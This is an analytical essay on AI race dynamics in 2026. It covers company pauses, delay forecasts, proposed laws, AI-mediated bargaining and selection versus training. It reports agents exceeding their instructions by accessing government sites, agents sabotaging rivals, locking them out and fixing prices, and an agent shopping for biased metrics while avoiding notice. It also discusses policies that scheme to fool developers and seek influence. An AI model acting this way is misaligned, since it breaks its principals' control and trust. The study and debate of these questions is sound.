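OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after disclosing that AI agents were exceeding their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. During the pause it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems,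 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The delay did not follow an accident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

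A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule.

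### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how progress continues when only pretraining is restricted. Developers can keep improving the models they have already pretrained, and this may be enough to produce an AI that can do all the work of AI research. Staff also keep finding better training methods. A run delayed from November to January can use what they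 learned in between, so it should produce a better model than the earlier run would have, which makes up for some of the lost time.

Existing models also help with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup comes from AI. Delaying the next model leaves all of that help in place.

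Amodei has proposed another way to slow AI progress, a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A two-week wait can therefore achieve more than a one-time six-week delay, because it applies to every new model.

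Even these waits would delay superintelligence only briefly, because researchers could keep working with the best model that had finished its wait, which would be only slightly behind the newest one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

All these figures are medians from one group's model, have wide uncertainty, and cover only the effect on capabilities. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its weights, the delay could matter far more than one would expect from the figure of two or three days.

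### How well the race explains these decisions

Many of the companies' statements are what one would expect from people in a trap. Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", a remark Downes (2026) quotes at third hand in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's September call to slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. If they meant it, they would all prefer a slower race but don't want to slow down alone.

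A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why a company that takes the danger seriously might still refuse to stop. Such a company might think a good outcome has an 80 percent chance if it builds the technology itself, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely, which is a reason to race even without hostility or a desire for profit. But if two companies each believe this about themselves, both will race even though at least one of them is wrong.

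Anthropic's delay can also fit the racing model. A leader that knows how far ahead it is can use some of that lead for safety, and Amodei compared the six weeks with a lead of a few months. So the delay doesn't show that the company is free of competitive pressure. The model would predict that Anthropic becomes less willing to wait as its rivals catch up.

OpenAI's decisions fit the race model less well. That model has one finish line, and nothing goes wrong before someone crosses it. In 2026, things went wrong during the race, and some of the harm fell on the developer, because the agents had broken into its own systems. A company has selfish reasons to fix such problems. An AI system that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product for many customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. These are examples of the restraint Alexander calls utility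 maximization, but it offers less protection against a fault that appears only when it is too late to repair.

Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards, and calls this a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but thinks Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. If he is right that the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, the higher standards aren't worth the faster race to superintelligence.

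The events of 2026 count against the crudest account of multipolar traps, in which no company can ever slow down alone, but they don't show that companies slow down enough. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's research continued during its delay. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

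### Attempts at enforcement

Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison between METR's evaluators inside Anthropic and the officials who supervise banks. Bank supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator without that power can tell the public that a company is cutting corners, but can't stop the company. The race could end only if each company expected its rivals to be stopped too.

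Governments had begun to propose such rules by the end of 2026. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact could make it easier to see what rivals are doing, but none of those four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development.

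The American proposals have more force. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by then.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
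| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to slowing the race, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to automate AI research sometime in 2027.

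A law that applied only to releases would leave much of the race unrestricted, because a company can use a model to build the next one long before selling it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company register a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The company could keep training in the meantime. If the law blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

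Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that a company could cheat. For example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would easily spot that trick but could miss a subtler one. The limit is itself a proxy, and companies under pressure from rivals have a strong incentive to look for ways around it.

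A law that binds only American companies could also let China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland thinks people will need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than that lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, which would also show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing the race. The two disagree mostly about how long it takes to make AI safe, which determines whether a domestic law is enough.

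### What a binding pause would repair

The race affects how long companies spend looking for faults and fixing them, but it does not cause the faults, which arise in training. GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorized behavior would have needed fixing even if OpenAI had had no competitors.

A small change to the racing model separates the two. Suppose that even a team that takes every precaution builds an AI that works only with probability *q*, because everyone misses some faults. The winner's AI then works with probability *qs*. The teams still choose the same *s*, because *q* reduces the gain and the loss from cutting corners in the same proportion. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 that know nothing about their capabilities, *s* is 0.5.

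| Chance that full precautions work (*q*) | Disaster with two racing teams | Disaster with one careful team |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% |

Ending the race removes most of the danger if full precautions nearly always work. It helps much less if they usually fail, because people would still need to find out how to build a safe system. Nobody knows how often full precautions work.

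A binding pause would help most with faults that companies already know about, because a company that fixed them would not lose customers to a rival that didn't. It would also help with security, because guarding a model's weights takes time and money, and companies know quite a lot about how to do it. Better alignment would not remove the need for this work, because a stolen model that did exactly what the thief wanted would be aligned with its new user. Apart from security, the race passes the aligned-systems test, since the disaster that the teams risk is an AI that doesn't do what they want.

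For faults that no test reveals, a pause raises *q* only if researchers use the time to discover the faults and learn to fix them. A pause could also end badly if companies accumulated better training methods during it and used them all at once afterward. Larsen and colleagues think the extra time would probably still be worth having, especially if the limits were lifted gradually.

There is reason to tie the end of a pause to results rather than a date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI has moved some way towards such conditions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally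 with a full, evidence-based argument about the risks. But someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. If that decision depends on a fixed set of tests, every company waiting to restart will have a reason to train its models to pass them.

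## AI-assisted bargaining and deliberation as a way out

Any treaty or law that would end a race has to be negotiated, and negotiation is slow. Forethought, a research organization, thinks AI could soon make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold each other to account. If agreements became easy to reach and binding, rivals could behave like the imaginary actor in the single-actor test. The two car-seat firms would agree to keep their checks, and the fish farmers would all run their filters.

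Better bargaining would not help the owner with the misleading gauge, because that owner has nobody to bargain with. So at best, it can prevent the harms that pass the single-actor test.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which mediates between people who disagree about politics. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

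About five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. Before anyone sees a statement, the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the top drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

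The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, chose one member of each group as mediator and offered the mediators a bonus for every statement of theirs that their group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, though, and had no round of criticism. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time.

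People's views also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so an 80 to 20 split scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such change in every five discussions. Scores didn't rise when people only read one another's opinions, but they seemed to rise when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so having a mediator may matter more than having an AI.

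The statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a matching weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36.

But no decision depended on these discussions, and nobody had to give anything up. The experiments show that AI can find wording that people with different views will endorse. Rivals in a trap often already agree on the outcome they would all prefer, but each gains by breaking an agreement to pursue it.

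### From mediators to delegates

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) considered how to include far more people. They warned that a system seeking a huge group's endorsement might write short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them. They suggested splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process with groups of ten tables and finally with the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

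Reading and criticizing statements still takes time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. An agent interviews its user, then joins discussions, proposes statements and ranks other agents' proposals, often while the user is away.

Users can correct anything their agents write, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Some of the opinions probably needed revising. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic.

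Low and colleagues also found that the statements agents recognized as their own tended to be vague. A model told to be specific wrote statements that were easier for a policymaker to use, but fewer agents recognized them. The size of this drop depended heavily on which model was the judge. According to GPT-5.4 mini, the website's winning statements represented agents better than a plain summary did in 62 percent of clear cases, while the specific statements did so in only 26 percent. According to Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 93 and 87 percent. With only ten discussions and two judges that disagree this much, the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

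Once these statements affect decisions, people will have reasons to manipulate them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a way to train models to produce the same consensus even if a participant hides instructions to the AI in an opinion. Other people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already skeptical of the technology.

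Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that doing so misreads Habermas, for whom some consensus is a precondition for good discussion rather than its aim. A group can endorse a statement without having thought more carefully about the question.

### Cattle, lawyers and AI agents

Economists have a more ambitious version of the idea, in which AI agents make deals that involve payments. It goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which discusses a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's land and eat the crops. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* gives a version in which each steer does $100 of damage and the herd ends up at three, whether the law favors the rancher or the neighbor.

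Suppose five steers would earn the rancher $250, $180, $120, $80 and $40. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, only the first three are worth keeping. If the cattle may roam freely, the rancher would like to keep all five, but the farmer can offer $90 to get rid of the fourth and $70 to get rid of the fifth. Both are better off with this deal, and the herd is again three, so the law affects only who pays whom.

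This works only if bargaining costs less than the neighbors gain from the deal. Removing the last two steers prevents $200 of damage and costs the rancher $120 in earnings, so the neighbors have $80 to share. If a lawyer charges $150 to write the contract, they won't make the deal, and all five steers will stay. Economists call such expenses *transaction costs*, which include the cost of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing the deal.

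Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could reduce these costs to almost nothing. Everyone would have an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A delivery truck's agent might find that driving down one street costs more because a child with asthma lives there, and either pay the residents or take another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a price.

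One obstacle is that people can bluff. Suppose a developer can afford to pay $150,000 in total and needs the consent of ten homeowners, each of whom would accept $10,000. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter their lowest acceptable price and that software turns these into one offer. He thinks nobody gains by exaggerating, since everyone receives the same payment. But if every owner must agree, the payment has to be at least as high as the highest price entered. An owner who enters $15,000 raises everyone's payment to $15,000, which the developer can just afford. If the developer had only $140,000, the same bluff would prevent a deal that suited everyone. Faster communication doesn't remove the temptation to bluff. Krier would also charge people a fee based on the price they claim, which could remove it, but somebody needs the power to collect the fee.

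Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), also expect agents to make it much cheaper to compare prices, negotiate and monitor contracts. They add that each person can have good reason to use an agent even if everyone ends up worse off when all do. For example, if AI can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, each applicant gains by sending more. Employers then receive too many to read and find it harder to pick the right person. Cheap agents can therefore create new multipolar traps even if they help people escape others.

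### Making a promise binding

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Suppose the car-seat firms' agents agree that both firms will keep their checks. Each owner still gets two more points by dropping them, so the agreement doesn't change either owner's incentives.

Krier accepts that the state has to enforce contracts, but suggests that automated escrow could handle many of them. If each firm deposits 3 points with a third party and forfeits them for dropping its checks, a firm gets more by keeping its checks whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 4 if the rival keeps its checks, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops them, so both firms keep them. This requires someone to hold the deposits and a way to verify the checks. Krier also concedes that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can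 enforce them, and that some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, are too great to put a price on.

Computer programs might be able to bind themselves without a third party. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Each car-seat firm could submit this program: "Keep the checks if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise drop them." If both firms submit it, both keep their checks and get 5. A firm that submits anything else faces a rival that drops its checks, so it gets 3 at most. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, a situation Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*.

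Comparing programs word for word is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space wouldn't cooperate. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced the comparison with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. That works for short programs with clear logic. A modern AI system consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them and prove how the system will behave. The firm also has to show that it will run the program it submitted and that the owner can't overrule the program later.

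AI might be more useful for checking whether people keep their promises. The inspectors on Soviet whaling ships shared the crews' bonuses, whereas an AI inspector would have earned none. Governments could each have examined the AI before agreeing to use it, then had it count the whales and send only the totals abroad. They would still have had to worry about someone tampering with its cameras or secretly training it to favor one side.

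Detecting cheating faster can make an agreement hold even without a court. Suppose the car-seat firms make the same choice every month, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the market disappears. A firm that cheats by dropping its checks gains 2 points a month until its rival notices and does the same. From then on, the firm that cheated is 2 points a month worse off than if both had kept the agreement. Because each month counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the first six months carry 47 percent of the total weight and the first seven carry 52 percent. Cheating therefore leaves the firm better off overall if the rival takes seven months to notice, but not if it takes six.

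This depends on rivals being able to retaliate later, and they would have no chance to if one company could win the race to build a superintelligence during those six months. In that case, inspectors would have to catch a violation before it succeeded, and someone would have to be able to stop it.

### How well AI agents coordinate now

Current AI agents vary in how well they negotiate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, all running the company's own Claude models, had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging each other's work, for example by locking other agents out of their accounts. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5,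 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

The agents also had trouble sharing information. In another experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

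Copies of a model tend to reason alike, so they can all make the same mistake at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

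Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't automatically follow from intelligence or from aligning each agent. Mythos 5's results suggest that coordination can still improve quickly. But the groups tested consisted of copies of one model, and agents from rival companies may find it harder to trust each other.

### Agreements against everyone else

Agents that are good at reaching agreements can also fix prices. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

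Language models coordinate prices faster. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one watched a public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny.

For the sellers, this is a successful escape from a trap, because a price war would leave them all worse off. They avoided it in the same way the car-seat firms would like to avoid dropping their checks. Faster detection protects a price-fixing agreement as well as the checks, because a seller that cuts its price gets caught sooner. The agreements differ in their effect on outsiders, since parents benefit when car-seat firms keep their checks but pay more when the firms fix prices.

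Aligning each agent with its owner would not prevent this either, since the agents were doing what profit-seeking owners would want. The imaginary actor in the single-actor test would refuse to overcharge the buyers only because they are part of it.

Krier would give the buyers agents too. A coalition of thousands of buyers could refuse to pay the inflated price, much as his residents stand up to the factory. This could work for goods that people can do without for a while, but is less promising for medicine or electricity. Regulators would also have to monitor prices directly, because banning private messages didn't stop Anthropic's agents. And they would need to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, because a law against all deals between rivals would also forbid AI companies from agreeing to spend longer on safety tests.

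### Deals that only look good

Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine to maximize the group's approval, a proxy for real common ground. They found no sign that slanted statements explained why participants changed their minds. People in a small group can read a short statement and judge whether it reflects their view, but a long contract is much harder to judge.

Suppose a company trains negotiating agents to maximize their clients' satisfaction with each deal. A buyer looks only at the price, and a seller looks only at the payment date. The buyer's agent can get a lower price by accepting a large cancellation fee, and the seller's agent can get earlier payment by accepting unlimited responsibility for repairs. Both clients approve the deal, and both may regret it later. The agents have cooperated at their clients' expense, and they can make more of these deals as bargaining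 becomes easier.

Training on persuasion carries a similar risk. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes reward hacking in such systems to rewarding a change in someone's beliefs without specifying how that change should come about. A mediator rewarded whenever opposing sides agree could learn either to explain each side's concerns better or to mislead both sides.

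Krier expects competition to solve most of this, because people don't want an agent that cheats them and can easily switch to another. That seems plausible for an agent that negotiates rent, since a tenant soon discovers a bad lease, but much less plausible for one that negotiates a treaty, which might fail only once, 20 years later. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a shopping website may supply the agent and steer users toward whatever benefits the website. They treat alignment as the central design problem, which involves finding out what people want and making sure the agent acts on it.

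Even honest bargaining can settle on a bad measure. In some of Anthropic's experiments with the three programming languages, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent working in Rust had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but nobody had asked the users whether they cared about speed.

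The whaling nations made a similar mistake without AI when they agreed on a limit that ignored how rare each species was. Better negotiators might have reached that agreement sooner and enforced it more strictly, but the limit would still not have protected the rarest whales.

### Could aligned systems solve cooperation themselves?

In the debate over the Production Web, Kosoy and Shulman doubted that the bargaining research Critch wanted was so urgent, because aligned systems could do much of it themselves. Kosoy added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to rewrite themselves to be cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

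Tennenholtz's game shows how this could work. Suppose both car-seat firms run programs that always drop the checks, and one considers switching to the program that cooperates with exact copies of itself. If the rival doesn't switch, the firm still drops its checks and gets 3 points. If the rival also switches, both get 5. If the rival switches with probability *p*, the firm gains 2*p* points on average and risks nothing, so it should switch however small *p* is, as long as switching is free.

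Kosoy's argument holds if each system can verify what the other has become. If it can't, a rival could pretend to have switched, and a firm that trusted it would get 1 while the rival got 7. Better alignment between a system and its user doesn't solve this, because a perfectly loyal system might be the one pretending. Loyal systems could still help people develop better verification methods, perhaps much faster than human researchers would.

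Anthropic's experiments don't refute Kosoy. Few users would want their agent to sabotage a colleague's account, so the agents that did this weren't fully aligned. The price-fixing agents are a better example of agents serving their owners, and they cooperated easily.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Shulman himself thought that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people still developing the technology. At that stage, companies and governments have to decide how fast to go without knowing whether they can trust their AI advisers. If they could already be sure their systems were aligned, they would have much less reason to slow down.

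Governments can use AI systems they don't fully trust for work that people can check. Diplomats can read an AI-drafted treaty line by line, and each side can have its own experts look for loopholes. An AI system's assurance that the other side will comply is much harder to check, and so is its advice that a treaty is no longer necessary.

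## Selection among rivals compared with optimization inside one system

Competitive selection is the process by which actors with some traits survive and grow while others shrink or copy them. Under this pressure, firms that refuse to drop a shared value may lose most of the market to less scrupulous firms that outgrow them. Training an AI system also favors whatever scores well. People often describe training as a kind of evolution, and it shares a surprising amount of mathematics with competitive selection. An agreement that binds every rival can stop selection between firms by removing the advantage of dropping the value, but it does not address the goals that training may put into a single system.

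### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes when some members of a population do better than others. Let *z* be how much of the trait a firm has, and let *w* be the firm's growth divided by the average growth, so that *w* averages 1. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the change in the average trait as

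Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

The covariance term measures the change that comes from sorting. It is negative if firms with more of the trait tend to grow more slowly. The other term measures the average change within firms, such as when they copy one another, and gives more weight to faster-growing firms.

Suppose firms that keep some value start with half the market, and keeping it reduces their growth by 5 percent each period relative to other firms. These firms have *z* = 1 and all others have *z* = 0, so the average of *z* is the keepers' market share. If the others stay the same size, the keepers shrink to 95 percent of their previous size, and the average growth factor is 0.975. That makes *w* about 0.974 for the keepers and 1.026 for the others, and the covariance is −0.0128. If no firm adopts or drops the value, the other term is zero, and the keepers' share falls from 50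 to 48.7 percent. After *n* periods it is 0.95^*n*/(1 + 0.95^*n*).

| Periods | Market share of firms that keep the value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The two car-seat makers chose to drop their checks, but here, as on Alexander's island of rats, the value almost disappears even if nobody gives it up.

Sorting only happens when firms differ, so a law that made every firm keep the value would immediately bring the covariance to zero, however costly the value was. Changes inside firms can also offset the sorting. If one in forty of the firms without the value adopted it each period, perhaps because their employees insisted, the keepers' share would stay at half.

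### Changing one system step by step

To train an AI model, developers choose a *loss*, a number that is lower when the model does better at whatever they are scoring. Gradient descent works out how a slight increase in each of the model's parameters, or weights, would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

new θ = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇*L*(θ) for the slopes of the loss, and η for the step size. Take a model with one parameter, a loss of (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. If θ starts at 0, the slope is −6, so θ moves to 0.6. The next step takes it to 1.08. After 20 steps it is 2.97, close to the best value of 3, and this single system has improved without competing against any other.

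Frank shows that this is a limiting case of the Price equation, in which the covariance term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In a population of slightly different copies of one model, this slope approaches the gradient at a single point as the copies get closer to their average, and the step size replaces the variance. Biologists had reached a similar result. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation for evolving traits, Δ*z̄* = *G*∇ln *W̄*, is "literally gradient ascent", where *G* measures the heritable variation and *W̄* is average fitness.

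Frank stresses that the equation divides up change and assumes nothing about what causes it. It fits dog breeding, a price war and a neural network equally well, so we can't use it alone to predict which traits will win. That depends on what counts as fitness, which differs a great deal between markets and training.

| | Selection among rivals | Training one system |
|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | Firms or AI systems that exist side by side | The parameters of one system, from step to step |
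| **Who sets the standard** | Nobody in particular; customers, investors and laws all affect who grows | The developers, who choose the score |
| **Speed** | Often months or years per round | Often thousands of steps a day |
| **Foresight** | None in the sorting, though owners may see what is coming | None in a single step, though developers can stop or change the score |
| **What comes out** | The rivals that are left | A system that may pursue a goal of its own outside training |

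If each period in the market example is a quarter of a year, the keepers' decline to 4 percent takes 15 years. That leaves time to pass a law, but no single firm can change what the market rewards. A developer, by contrast, can change the score right away if somebody notices that it is wrong.

The last row matters most for the choice of remedy. A firm may survive without trying to, just because its habits were cheaper. A trained AI system can search for ways to bring about an outcome, including in situations its developers never scored. In this process, called learned optimization, the system pursues what its training rewarded or instilled. Its goal then no longer depends on whether its makers have rivals.

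### Influence-seekers in one computer or a whole economy

Part II of Christiano's 2019 post is about a goal of this kind. Training searches through a huge number of *policies*, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Christiano expects that some of them may seek influence, meaning control of armies as well as sway over people. These policies would score well too, because people go on to use and trust systems that do well in training, which gives those systems influence.

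A reader thought this sounded circular, since training rewards the score and not the influence it brings. Christiano replied with the example of a policy whose goal is to have paper clips in the very long run. The policy reasons that it needs a good score now to get paper clips later, so it earns one, and gradient descent may then select it. This can happen even though training doesn't reward the goal itself, because the scores don't distinguish this policy from one that shares the developers' goals.

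This differs from ordinary reward hacking. The boat that circled to collect bonuses cheated openly. John Maxwell, a commenter on the post, pointed out that a boat with longer-term plans would have finished the race properly to fool its developers. Christiano's argument applies only to systems that understand the world well enough to see why fooling their developers would help them, and the boat lacked that understanding.

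He didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many more goals would give a system a reason to seek influence than would match the intended goal. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so a system might get its goals roughly right before it is clever enough to scheme. If those goals were still imperfect at that point, though, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

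Selecting against influence-seeking behavior is difficult because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. The defenses, which Christiano compares to immune systems, work only while they are smarter than the systems they are meant to detect.

He says the danger is the same whether the reasoning happens "within a single computer" or across an economy of interacting agents. In an economy, engineers may tinker with an automated company and keep whatever makes it grow, until growth is its only goal. Shulman stated the common principle in the comments: things that try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so, which is also why living things are good at surviving and spreading.

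An economy offers influence-seekers more places to hide, but Christiano also lists competition among the things that can keep them from taking over. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, used this point to object to Christiano's scenario of a crisis in which many systems fail or turn on people at once and people cannot recover. Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose and should police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, he wrote, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered that simultaneous power grabs may not take much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at about the same time.

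Jan Kulveit suggested a different reason for hope. Scheming takes extra computation, so developers might suppress it by penalizing systems for the amount of computation they use. This would be easiest for a developer that could accept somewhat lower performance, which is harder to do when it has rivals.

### Does selection favor selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) puts much more weight on rivalry. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

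"Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Lions that kill other males' cubs leave more descendants, though no lion is trying to maximize its fitness. In Hendrycks's AI example, one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can and can also commit crimes when they are profitable, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

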